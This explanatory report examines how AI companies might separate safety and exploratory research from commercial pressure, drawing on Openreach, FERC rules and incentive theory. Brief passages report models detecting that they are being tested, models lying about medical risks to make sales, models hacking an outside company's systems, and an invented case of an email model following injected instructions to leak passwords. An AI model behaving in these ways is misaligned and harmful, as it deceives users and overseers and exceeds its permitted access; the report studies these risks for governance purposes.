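# Separating research from commercial work in AI organisations: structures, firewalls and the evidence that they work

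## What research and commercial teams do in an AI company, and where they collide

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. The best-known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. Each employs researchers who study how to build, understand and control AI models, and commercial staff who build, price, sell and ship products or use them to raise money. The two groups use the same computers and models, and ultimately report to the same management. Critics argue that this arrangement lets sales pressure determine what researchers study, what they publish and which models go on sale. Proposed remedies range from giving the research teams their own reporting line to putting them under separate ownership.

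### How a model gets built, and who decides

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other data. In pretraining, they feed a model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they adapt the base model to its uses by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They alternate training with tests until the model meets the specification. Engineers then combine it with a chat interface, web access and filters against harmful content. The fifth stage is deployment, and the sixth is monitoring and updating.

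Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the process more briefly in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* as building a large computer, pretraining a model on it, then drawing out the model's latent abilities. He adds that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level of pretraining. Evaluation is therefore partly a search for things nobody planned, and it is hard to say when the search has gone on long enough.

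How a company decides at each stage is only partly public. At OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits" before they can start a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) now do part of the work, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) maintained that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

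*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how OpenAI made release decisions as of October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which chose whether to send a case up to the company's leadership and the board. Leadership decided what to do, and the board could overrule it. Caputo worried that the chief executive picked the advisory group, after consulting the board, while the board relied on that group to learn what the chief executive might prefer to play down.

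In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, while its president, Greg Brockman, took over the ChatGPT business, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness Team. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

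AI companies also use models internally before releasing them to customers. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A safety check done only when a model is released to customers misses this internal use.

### Three kinds of research

Researchers in such a company do at least three different jobs, and commercial pressure threatens each of them in its own way.

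Exploratory research looks for new methods whose payoff is distant or uncertain. One example is continual learning, the attempt to build models that absorb new information over time without forgetting what they already know. Jerry Tworek, then a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted more computing power for this work, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*. The risk is that an impatient manager will move the chips to the current chatbot, where they can produce a result within weeks. But cutting exploratory research too deeply also hurts the company. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Exploratory research needs a budget that isn't cut after a bad quarter.

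Safety research and testing finds, measures or reduces the dangers of AI models, and includes the tests that inform release decisions. One such test checks whether a model can tell that it is being tested, because a model that can may behave well only during the test. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time. A result like that may delay a product and adds no features to it. Safety staff are therefore under pressure over time and cost, and they need enough time and money, as well as access to someone who can act on bad results.

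Product-harm research examines what a company's own products do to users and society, for instance whether people grow emotionally attached to a chatbot and how this affects their mental health. Outsiders can do some of it. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) instructed eight models to pursue sales while users asked about topics such as drug interactions. They found models lying about medical risks and discouraging users from seeing a doctor, and the models grew no more cautious as the possible consequences rose to life-threatening. But the scenarios were constructed, and to learn how often real customers meet such behaviour, a researcher needs the usage logs, which the company holds. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that economic incentives may keep companies from studying such harms thoroughly, or from publishing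 findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Product-harm researchers therefore need both access to data and permission to speak about what they find.

These needs conflict, so a structure that suits one kind of research can easily damage another. Distance from the product shields exploratory researchers from deadlines, but it would cut product-harm researchers off from the logs. Safety testers need early access to unfinished models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July reorganisation on that ground. He argued that integration gives safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*).

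### What a conflict of interest is

Critics usually describe the tension between research and commercial work as a conflict of interest. In medicine, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines this as a situation in which a secondary interest might unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is what the professional owes to others, such as valid research or a patient's welfare. The secondary interest is often money, but it can also be the wish for promotion or recognition. Most secondary interests are legitimate, but they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

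A conflict of interest is a situation, and a person can be in one without doing anything wrong. A safety tester who owns shares in the company has a conflict even if the shares never sway them and they report every result honestly, whereas inventing a result would be fraud. The National Academies report cites research suggesting that small gifts can influence decisions and that people may not notice the influence on themselves. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and they often cannot judge the decision either until the damage has happened. Rules on conflicts therefore deal with the circumstances in which people decide, so even a sincere assurance of personal integrity does not satisfy them.

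Ordinary disagreement over priorities is different from a conflict of interest. Two research directors who argue over whether next month's chips should go to language models or video models may both want only good science. Or suppose a new model would help hospitals immediately but would also benefit from another month of testing. Either consideration could reasonably come first, and the National Academies call such a clash a conflict of obligation. It becomes a conflict of interest when the person deciding also stands to gain from one of the answers.

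The definition fits some research at AI companies better than the rest. A safety tester owes an accurate judgement to the board and the public, and a product-harm researcher owes one to users. It is less clear who is owed a ten-year project on continual learning. Executives who drop it to improve the chatbot may be making a bad decision, but they haven't necessarily betrayed anyone's trust unless the company promised such research as part of a public mission. The main argument for protecting exploratory research is that executives may be short-sighted, and evidence about biased judgement does little to support that argument.

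### Five points of entry

Commercial pressure can affect researchers through five kinds of decision: which projects they work on, how much computing power they get, how they are paid and promoted, what they may publish, and what the company releases.

Managers' influence on the choice of projects is hard to see from outside because it comes before there are any results to suppress. Strauss and colleagues looked for signs of it in 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five AI companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly focused on work done before release, and only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. This pattern is consistent with commercial pressure, but the universities' share was only 6%, so commercial motives are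 unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lack of access to company data is another plausible reason.

Competition between research and commercial work is easiest to measure in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. The larger figure doesn't show that research has the upper hand, because it is the reported cost of training models, which are largely what Anthropic sells. Safety work gets a far smaller share. It used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, or 12% of the part used by AI agents doing research, according to Soni. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. In its draft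 prospectus, the company told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Running safeguards also takes computing power. OpenAI puts the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that deciding who gets computing power becomes more painful over time.

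Pay and promotion exert a less visible pressure. Caputo found no protection against removal for members of OpenAI's Preparedness Team or Safety Advisory Group in 2024, and proposed paying them from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth, so that they could stand up to the chief executive without risking their livelihoods. An interviewer in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* noted that Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees millionaires. A safety researcher who holds such shares gains when sales rise, whoever they report to. This is a conflict of interest by the definition above, though it does not show that any particular researcher has skewed a result.

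Companies hold back publications for two reasons. Findings about methods may help competitors, while findings about harm may bring lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Pachocki acknowledged the first concern when he released OpenAI's internal measurements of pretraining progress. He wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because the data give rivals a clearer picture of the company's position, but he concluded that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Commercial concerns were therefore part of the decision even though the publication was meant to serve safety. Outsiders seldom learn of cases in which such concerns prevented publication.

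Research and revenue meet most directly in the decision to release a model. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic ties customer usage and revenue to new models and describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to remain competitive, The Indian Express reported. At OpenAI, Chen told staff in July 2026 that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened greatly, which made coordination on safety harder than ever, according to PYMNTS. Rodriguez writes that in every week one company waits, a rival can win its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI's rules reserved the company's right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI released Astra after testers had told the company that they could not tell whether the model was safe.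 Commercial pressure does not always prevail, since Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for Claude was growing very fast, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The sums at stake have grown abruptly. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, then reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. The company has since listed its shares, and OpenAI is preparing to do the same, so outside shareholders will have a growing say in what counts as a good quarter. The dangers have also become less hypothetical. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused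 some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, and that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The chief executives of both companies have called for a slower pace while competing to release the next model. Companies can redraw reporting lines in an afternoon and set up new boards and legal entities within months, but the question is which separation, if any, changes what people do.

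## The kinds of separation, from reporting lines to ownership

Regulators of telephone and energy networks have dealt with this question for decades, and their definitions are the most exact available. The problem arises when a company owns a network that its rivals must use and also sells services over it. In Britain, BT, the former state telephone monopoly, owned the "local loop", the wires between telephone exchanges and homes. It sold broadband over those wires in competition with firms that rented them, so it could win customers by giving its rivals slow or inferior access.

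An AI company is in a position similar to BT's because it sells the models that its own safety testers judge. But a regulator can check whether BT's rivals got the same product, price and delivery time as BT's own sales arm. Outsiders have no comparable standard for judging whether a safety report is as frank as it should be.

### Cave's six degrees

In 2006 the economist Martin Cave put the possible remedies on a scale in a paper called "Six degrees of separation". Cullen International's *Models of separation, equivalence of treatment and the role of the supervisory committee* (2019) reproduces it in a comparison of ten countries. At the weak end is accounting separation, in which the company merely reports the costs and revenues of the network apart from those of its retail business. At the strong end is ownership separation, in which the network has different owners. The six degrees lie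 between them:

1. Wholesale division: a separate division sells access to rivals, but the company's retail arm keeps a preferential route.
2. Virtual separation: rivals and the retail arm get access on equal terms, with no physical split.
3. Business separation: the network business has its own offices, brand and computer systems.
4. Business separation with localised incentives: the unit's senior managers also have incentives of their own.
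5. Business separation with separate governance: the unit also gets a divisional board, with non-executive directors independent of the group.
6. Legal separation: the network becomes a company of its own, under the same owner.

Cave treats incentives as a separate degree of separation, so moving people to another building without changing what earns them a bonus is a weaker remedy than doing both. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, adapted the scale for BT in *Strengthening Openreach’s strategic and operational independence* (2016). It noted that each step constrains the company more tightly but also intrudes further into its business.

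In practice, the order is looser than the list suggests. The Swedish operator Telia put its network into a subsidiary, Skanova, in 2008, which is legal separation. But Ofcom found that the two companies shared information, systems and staff, and that Telia could appoint anyone it liked to Skanova's board. According to Cullen International, observers saw the move as an attempt to pre-empt compulsory separation. The Swedish regulator never endorsed it, and Telia reabsorbed the subsidiary in 2018. In France, the electricity company EDF owned all of the grid operator RTE but no longer controlled it from 2010. EDF appointed only a third of RTE's supervisory board, while staff and the French government supplied the rest. An AI company could therefore have a separate legal entity without an independent board, or the reverse.

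### Rules for an information barrier

Cave's scale barely covers who may share information with whom, which American energy law sets out in more detail. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees companies that run power lines or gas pipelines and have affiliates that trade power or gas. A trader who learned early that a power line was about to close could profit at the expense of competitors. FERC's *The Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers Include Three Primary Rules* summarises the rules meant to prevent this. The independent-functioning rule requires network staff and marketing staff to work independently of each other. The no-conduit rule prohibits passing non-public network information to marketing staff. The transparency rule makes companies publish information that helps outsiders detect favouritism.

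The full text, *Standards of Conduct* (2022) in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars companies from using anyone, including contractors and consultants, as a go-between to get round the barrier. If protected network information leaks to marketing staff, the company must usually post it on its website immediately, which removes the staff's advantage. When an employee moves between the two functions, the company must post the person's name, both job titles and the date of the move for 90 days. The company must also keep separate books and appoint a chief compliance officer.

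Exceptions allow staff to exchange information they need to keep the system running or restore it, provided they record the exchange and keep the record for five years. An AI company would need a similar exception, because a barrier that hides an unfinished test from sales staff could also hide it from the engineers who can repair the model.

The rules apply to people who "actively and personally" do network or marketing work from day to day, so a senior executive can oversee both groups. FindLaw's *FERC Standards of Conduct and Business Support Functions*, a legal note on an earlier version of the rules, observes that responsibility for the two functions merges at some level of management. That executive may not pass on protected information, but can still control budgets and careers in both groups.

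### Six degrees for an AI company

The scale needs some adjustment for an AI company, because budgets and computing power matter more than equal access for rivals. The main proposals fall into six degrees, and each requires the ones before it.

An information barrier stops draft findings, test results or sales plans from passing between researchers and commercial staff. American regulators required one between stock analysts and investment bankers. With a separate reporting line, the head of research answers to the chief executive or the board rather than a product manager. Functional separation also gives the research unit its own management, budget and pay arrangements, but keeps it in the same company.

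Legal separation gives the unit its own accounts, directors and written purpose under the same owner, as AT&T did with Bell Labs. With a separate controlling body, the owner can no longer appoint or dismiss most of the people who direct the unit. OpenAI and Anthropic have bodies of roughly this kind, but above the whole company. Under ownership separation, no common parent profits from both functions. Even a small shareholding can count as control under American energy rules, which presume control at 10% or more of the votes unless the company shows otherwise.

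The table sets these degrees against the five kinds of decision through which commercial pressure reaches researchers.

| Degree | Choice of projects | Computing power | Pay and promotion | Publication | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | Open | Open | Open | Partly closed: sales staff cannot lobby against drafts they have not seen | Open |
| Separate reporting line | Partly closed: product managers lose their say, top executives keep theirs | Open | Partly closed: product managers no longer appraise researchers | Partly closed: product managers cannot edit reports | Open, though findings reach the top |
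| Functional separation | Closed within the agreed budget | Closed until the next budget | Closed if staff hold no company shares | Partly closed: top executives can still refuse | Open |
| Legal separation | Closed within the agreed budget | Closed while a supply contract lasts | Closed if staff hold no group shares | Closed on paper, but the owner can replace the directors | Open |
| Separate controlling body | Closed, apart from the owner's hold on funding | Closed while a supply contract lasts | Closed if staff hold no group shares | Closed unless a contract restricts it | Closed only if the body controls the whole company |
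| Ownership separation | Closed unless the AI company remains the main funder | Closed if the unit has other suppliers | Closed if staff hold no shares in the AI company | Closed unless a contract restricts it | Open unless law or contract gives the unit a veto |

Separation helps least with release decisions. It protects the person who reports a flaw, but stopping a launch takes authority, which a company can give to a team without moving it or withhold from one that is completely separate.

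The right degree of separation also depends on the type of research. Functional separation can be enough for exploratory work if the company commits funding for several years. Separate ownership leaves researchers who study product harms free to publish, but they may lose access to the company's usage logs.

### Independence, oversight and specialisation

Separation concerns who shares a manager, a budget or an owner, while independence is the ability to reach a decision that the other side dislikes. When Ofcom planned its reform of BT, it said the most direct measure of success would be whether the network unit's board took decisions without undue influence from the parent. Skanova shows that a company can create a separate entity without giving it that freedom. A researcher with a secure post and a strong reputation may have some independence without any separation.

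Oversight means that someone else checks decisions without taking them over. Ofcom's *The Openreach Monitoring Unit* describes the regulator's unit for checking whether BT's network company acts in the interests of all its customers. Sweden has relied on oversight alone since 2018. Cullen International reports that the Swedish regulator considered Telia's internal organisation irrelevant as long as Telia followed strict rules on equal treatment.

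Specialisation only divides the work. A safety team with its own name and experts is specialised, but if it belongs to the product division, the head of that division can still overrule it, withhold chips from it or dismiss its members. Cave's wholesale division is the telecoms equivalent.

### What happened at Openreach

BT went through two of these degrees in turn, and researchers and regulators have studied the results closely. By mid-2005, according to Cadman's *Remedies for Non-Price Discrimination* (2015), rivals had put their own equipment into only 321 of Britain's 5,581 exchanges. They served 85,000 of about eight million broadband lines this way, compared with over two million in France. Rivals complained of slow product development, inferior wholesale products and poor ordering processes, and Ofcom agreed.

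In September 2005 BT gave Ofcom undertakings to avoid a referral to the competition authorities. It created Openreach, a functionally separate division with its own management incentives, to run the local network. It also accepted "equivalence of inputs", which required BT's retail arm to buy the same products as its rivals, on the same terms and through the same processes. Over the following decade the share of broadband connections that rivals served over BT's local loops rose from 2% to 40%, according to Ofcom.

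It is hard to say how much of that rise was due to separation, because in the same year Ofcom cut the price of renting a local loop by 85% and set up an adjudicator to repair the rental process. Cadman tried to distinguish the causes by finding the "marginal exchange", where a rival would be indifferent between installing its own equipment and reselling BT's service. If rivals expect less discrimination, smaller exchanges become worth entering. Cadman estimated that the undertakings made between 282 and 951 more exchanges worth entering and added between 6 and 31 percentage points to the share of premises that rivals could serve. The price cut added 796 exchanges and 11 points. The undertakings may therefore have had a much smaller effect than the price cut, or a rather larger one. They also combined functional separation with equivalence of inputs, so even the upper estimate does not isolate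 the effect of separation.

The evidence on investment is contradictory. Sidak and Vassallo (2015), in *Did Separating Openreach from British Telecom Benefit Consumers?*, compared Britain with 33 other developed countries. They found that British broadband prices were lower than their model predicted, but that investment and customer satisfaction had fallen, and judged that these losses outweighed the gain. Their price models use data only from 2008 to 2010, after Openreach started work in January 2006, so they cannot show whether Britain already differed from the other countries before the split. Cadman found that BT was three to ten times more likely to install fibre where rivals were using its local loops than where the cable company Virgin Media was present. This suggests competition from those rivals encouraged BT to invest, although BT and its rivals may also have preferred the same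 profitable areas.

By 2016 Ofcom had concluded that the undertakings stopped BT from supplying rivals with worse products than its own retail arm received, but did not affect decisions about which products to build. BT Group's chief executive appointed the head of Openreach and reviewed its annual plan before the group's board approved it. The board also had to approve any investment above £75 million. The parent controlled most of the research on major network upgrades, and in January 2015 BT announced its choice of technology for faster broadband before it formally consulted the rivals who would depend on it. At that time only 2% of premises could get fibre all the way to the building, compared with 60% or more in the leading countries. According to ITPro's *MPs accuse BT of underinvesting in Openreach broadband rollout*, a committee of MPs concluded that Openreach was losing hundreds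 of millions of pounds of investment a year because BT owned it. An AI company that gives its researchers separate managers but keeps control of large computing budgets would likewise keep its influence over which projects they can pursue.

BT agreed to the legal separation of Openreach in March 2017. Openreach became a company with its own board, most of whose members have no affiliation with BT, and 31,000 employees moved to it on 1 October 2018, according to Ofcom's *Delivering a more independent Openreach*. BT still owned Openreach and, under Ofcom's design, set its total budget. Ofcom decided against a full split mainly because of the cost, above all to BT's pension scheme.

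BT Group, the parent company, also still influences careers at Openreach. In November 2026 Openreach announced that BT Group's chief financial officer would take the parent's seat on the Openreach board, and that a BT Group finance director would become Openreach's finance chief (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach Chairman Mike McTighe steps down as UK Board gets reshuffled*). A manager who comes from the parent and may hope to return has a reason to stay in its favour.

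Ofcom's *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017), whose record runs to September 2025, reports few breaches and no new formal investigations in the latest year. This is evidence that people follow the new rules, but it doesn't show that the rules improved investment.

Fibre coverage rose from 6% of homes in 2018 to 78% in March 2026, according to Mann (2026), in *Ofcom sets out full-fibre plans*. Most of the increase came after a second reform in 2021, when coverage was still below a quarter and Ofcom brought in rules to encourage competing networks. Ofcom credits those rules for the growth, and some of the new lines belong to other companies. Quality of service also remains a concern, because a company can treat its customers equally and still serve them all poorly. In 2026 Ofcom introduced minimum standards for Openreach's repairs and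 installations in areas where it is unlikely to face competition (Computer Weekly, *Ofcom sets out regulation to push UK gigabit broadband to ‘final phase’*).

Cadman (2019) also gave a theoretical reason to doubt that legal separation did much, arguing that it changes neither costs nor demand and so has no direct effect on incentives. TalkTalk (2016), a rival operator that stood to gain from a weaker BT, likewise expected BT's incentives to stay the same, but concluded that only a full split would be enough. Cadman instead thought equivalence of inputs had already removed the advantage BT could get from favouring itself.

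Experience in other industries gives little support to the weaker forms of separation. Cullen International reports that Australia's competition authority found the functional separation of Telstra, a telecoms operator, largely ineffective. In electricity, the European Commission concluded in 2007 that legal and functional separation had not done enough to prevent discrimination. It then required companies either to split or to accept much stricter rules on who governs the grid.

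### A flaw found two weeks before launch

An invented example shows how the degrees of separation would work in an AI company. Alder plans to launch a model that manages customers' email. Two weeks before the launch, Noor, a safety tester, finds that the model obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages and will forward a customer's passwords to a stranger. Fixing this would take about six weeks.

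If Alder has no separation, Noor works for the head of product, who has promised the launch to customers. He can delay her finding by asking for more tests until the launch date has passed, soften it by changing "serious flaw" to "known limitation", or bury it by leaving her report out of the launch file.

An information barrier keeps the result from the head of product while Noor checks it, so he cannot pressure her during that time. It also keeps the result from the engineers who could start fixing the problem, unless Alder has a recorded exception for urgent safety information. The executive who manages both teams can still do everything the head of product could do without the barrier.

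Suppose Noor's team reports directly to the chief executive. The head of product can argue against the finding but can no longer edit it. The chief executive can still order a second opinion that arrives after the launch, or give the board a milder summary. Noor also has to ask the product division for the chips she needs to repeat her test, and the division can say it has none to spare until after the launch.

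Functional separation solves the problem with the chips by giving Noor's team its own, and her bonus no longer depends on the launch date. But the chief executive can still launch on time and decides next year's budget. Noor's manager knows this and may tone down the report without being asked.

Alder could move the team into a subsidiary, Alder Safety, whose written purpose is to report accurately on the company's models. Its directors would then have a formal duty that conflicts with burying the report. But if Alder appoints those directors and most are its own executives, they can label the finding "preliminary" and put off discussing it until next month's meeting, and Alder can replace any director who objects.

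If Alder can no longer appoint or dismiss most of the subsidiary's directors, they can complete the report and, if their contract with Alder permits it, publish it before the launch. Alder's chief executive can still go ahead with the launch. An independent board above Alder could order a postponement, but only if it learned of the flaw in time. Such a board usually depends on the chief executive for information, so Noor would need a direct route to it.

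Finally, suppose Noor works for an outside institute that shares no owner with Alder. Nobody at Alder can rewrite her report, cut her pay or move her to another job. But Alder decides when the institute gets the model, and may hand over an older version with three days left for testing. It can insist on reviewing the report before publication and, if it pays for the tests, hire a more accommodating institute next time. It can also launch the model whatever she finds, unless a law or a contract prevents it. And with less time and no access to Alder's internal systems, Noor might not have found the flaw.

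## The argument that separation changes incentives, premise by premise

Noor's case shows what each degree of separation stops her bosses from doing to a finding. Anyone who recommends separation must also believe that commercial pressure would push her bosses to do such things, and that the barrier prevents more harm than it causes. The full argument has six premises, and each faces a serious objection.

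1. Commercial goals distort research. Critics of this premise reply that commercial goals also discipline research. A company whose model leaks passwords loses customers, so it has a reason to find the leak. Researchers without that pressure may follow fashion or their own prestige instead.
2. A barrier inside one company can hold the pressure back. But some executive manages both sides of any internal barrier, and staff can guess what that person wants without receiving an instruction.
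3. The barrier holds even while the commercial side pays. Here the difficulty is that whoever sets next year's budget never needs to touch a report. A rule against interference can't catch researchers who soften their own findings for fear of a cut.
4. The separated unit still influences decisions. Yet the distance that protects its judgement may also keep it out of the meetings where people decide, and executives can praise its independence while ignoring its advice.
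5. Legal or ownership separation lasts and can be funded. Frontier research needs very expensive chips, so a separate organisation must sell something or take money from a company that does. Either way, the original pressure may return.
6. Research can be detached from products without ruining it. In AI, however, the product is often the thing under study, and researchers learn about it from usage logs, unfinished models and the engineers next door.

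The premises support different remedies. Supporters of a full split have to argue that internal barriers fail, since separate owners would be unnecessary if the barriers worked perfectly, and that an outside organisation can cover its costs. Supporters of a firewall have to argue that the barriers work. Both groups also have to argue that commercial goals distort research, that the research can continue after it is separated, and that someone will listen to its findings.

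The evidence on each premise follows in later sections. Economic theory helps to show what that evidence has to establish.

### Why a bonus for one task starves another

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measured well.

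In the model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, written t = (t₁, …, tₙ). The effort brings the employer a benefit B(t) and costs the employee C(t) in strain. The employer cannot see effort, only a set of imperfect measurements, x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the average result of the effort and ε is random error with variances and covariances Σ. Pay consists of a fixed salary β and bonus rates α on the measured results. The employee dislikes risk to a degree r, and so values the contract at

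αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα.

The last term is the discount for an uncertain bonus. The salary only divides the gains between the two sides, so the best contract maximises their joint surplus,

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

given that the employee will choose whatever effort maximises αᵀμ(t) − C(t). The difficulty lies in this condition, because the employee responds to what the employer measures and the employer cares about B.

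Suppose there are two tasks, and the employer can measure the first exactly and the second not at all. If the employee still does some of each, the best bonus rate on the first task is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The fraction is how much unmeasured effort the employee drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If an hour spent building features is worth $100, an hour of testing is worth $300, and each extra hour of building displaces 12 minutes of testing, the best bonus is $40 an hour. If it displaces more than 20 minutes, the best bonus is negative.

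Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered employees who care only about their total hours, not how they divide them. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task then draws all their effort to it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a flat salary, even to an employee who does not mind risk.

Suppose Alder, the invented company, asks Noor both to build features and to test them. The hourly values are again $100 and $300, and testing is useful for up to 20 hours a week per employee. Noor willingly works 40 hours for her salary. Beyond that, the strain of each extra hour rises steadily, reaching $50 at the tenth. Alder can count features exactly but can't tell a careful test from a careless one.

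On a flat salary, Noor splits her week evenly, as Alder asks, and produces $8,000 of value. If Alder adds a bonus of $50 for each hour of feature work, Noor works 50 hours and spends them all on features, because every hour of testing would lose her $50 in bonus. She works a longer week but produces only $5,000, less $250 for the strain of overtime.

Now suppose Alder hires a second employee. The table leaves out salaries and bonuses, since these only move money between Alder and its staff.

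| Arrangement for two employees | Hours on features | Hours of testing | Value | Strain of overtime | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both do both tasks on a flat salary | 40 | 40 | $16,000 | $0 | $16,000 |
| Both do both tasks with the feature bonus | 100 | 0 | $10,000 | $500 | $9,500 |
| One builds with the bonus, one tests on a flat salary | 50 | 40 | $17,000 | $250 | $16,750 |

Specialists do far better than two employees on the bonus, but only $750 better than two on a flat salary. Alder could therefore avoid most of the harm by dropping the bonus. Separation is more useful when a company can't easily drop the reward, for instance because its staff already hold shares, though the testers would have to give theirs up.

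In the general version of the result, the employer gives the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the organisation of company research may reflect this principle, but their supporting evidence comes from other work. For example, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives. This fits the idea that companies weaken incentives to protect things they can't measure, but it supports separating researchers only indirectly.

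Some tasks are also hard to separate. A factory worker can trade care for speed in a single movement, and an engineer decides how careful to be while writing the code. A more serious limitation for this debate is that the employer in the model wants both tasks done well, and the distortion comes from the employee's pay. If Alder's chief executive would rather not hear about a flaw, a better bonus scheme offers little protection, because the chief executive designs it. Solving that problem means changing who controls the unit.

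### How organisations drift away from long-term work

Exploratory research can decline even without badly designed bonuses. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, traced the problem to ordinary learning from experience. For March, exploration includes search, experimentation and risk taking, and exploitation includes refinement, efficiency and execution. An organisation that only explores collects undeveloped ideas and does nothing especially well, while one that only exploits gets stuck with an adequate method that is worse than the alternatives it never tried.

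Exploration and exploitation compete for the same resources, and exploration is at a disadvantage because its returns are less certain, come later and often benefit a different part of the organisation. A team that tunes a chatbot can see results within days. It gets better at tuning, which makes tuning more rewarding the next time, while an untried method is compared with one the team has spent years learning to use well. March concluded that this kind of learning works in the short run but can destroy an organisation in the long run.

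He also simulated an organisation of 50 people trying to describe a reality with 30 features, each of which could take one of two values. The organisation had a "code" of official beliefs. Members gradually adopted the code, and the code gradually moved towards the beliefs of the more accurate members. Across 80 runs for each setting, organisations ended up with more accurate beliefs when members adopted the code slowly, because the code could improve only through members who disagreed with it. Beliefs were most accurate when members adopted the code slowly and the code moved quickly towards the beliefs of the more accurate members.

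This is an argument for both separation and contact, because a separate research unit may help its members keep an unusual view long enough to develop it, but the company benefits only if it then picks up what they have learned. However, nobody in the simulation observes reality directly, so it can't show how much disagreement a laboratory needs when it runs experiments every day.

### Paying people to argue opposite sides

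Safety testing raises a different problem, because a company needs someone to look for unwelcome evidence before it decides. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why an organisation might hire two people to argue opposite sides instead of one neutral investigator. They argue that if rewards depend on the decision and not on the quality of the evidence, one person has little reason to search on both sides, since evidence for one side can cancel evidence for the other.

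Suppose Alder can loosen a safeguard, tighten it or leave it alone. A search for evidence in favour of either change costs $3,000 worth of effort and succeeds one time in four. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and Alder leaves the safeguard alone. Alder can't check how hard anyone searched, so it pays a reward only when the evidence leads to a change.

A single investigator who runs one search has a 25% chance of causing a change. Running both raises that chance by only 12.5 points, to 37.5%. Alder must therefore offer a reward of $24,000 to make the second search worth its cost, and its expected payment is $9,000. With two advocates, each wins if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 18.75% of the time. A reward of $16,000 is then enough, and the expected payment to both is $6,000, exactly the cost of their effort. In general, if a search costs K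 and succeeds with probability x, the single investigator needs a reward of K/[x(1 − 2x)] and an advocate needs K/[x(1 − x)]. When x is a half or more, no such reward is large enough to make one person run both searches.

The result assumes that nobody can fabricate evidence. It also requires the decision maker to keep to the agreed rewards, a condition that *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) notes is unusual in this literature. A chief executive who decides bonuses after the launch has not made that commitment. A later extension, *Partisan Advocates*, allowed payment to depend on the information provided as well as the decision. It found that people who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues for a side. A company might therefore benefit from hiring safety researchers who badly want to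 find flaws.

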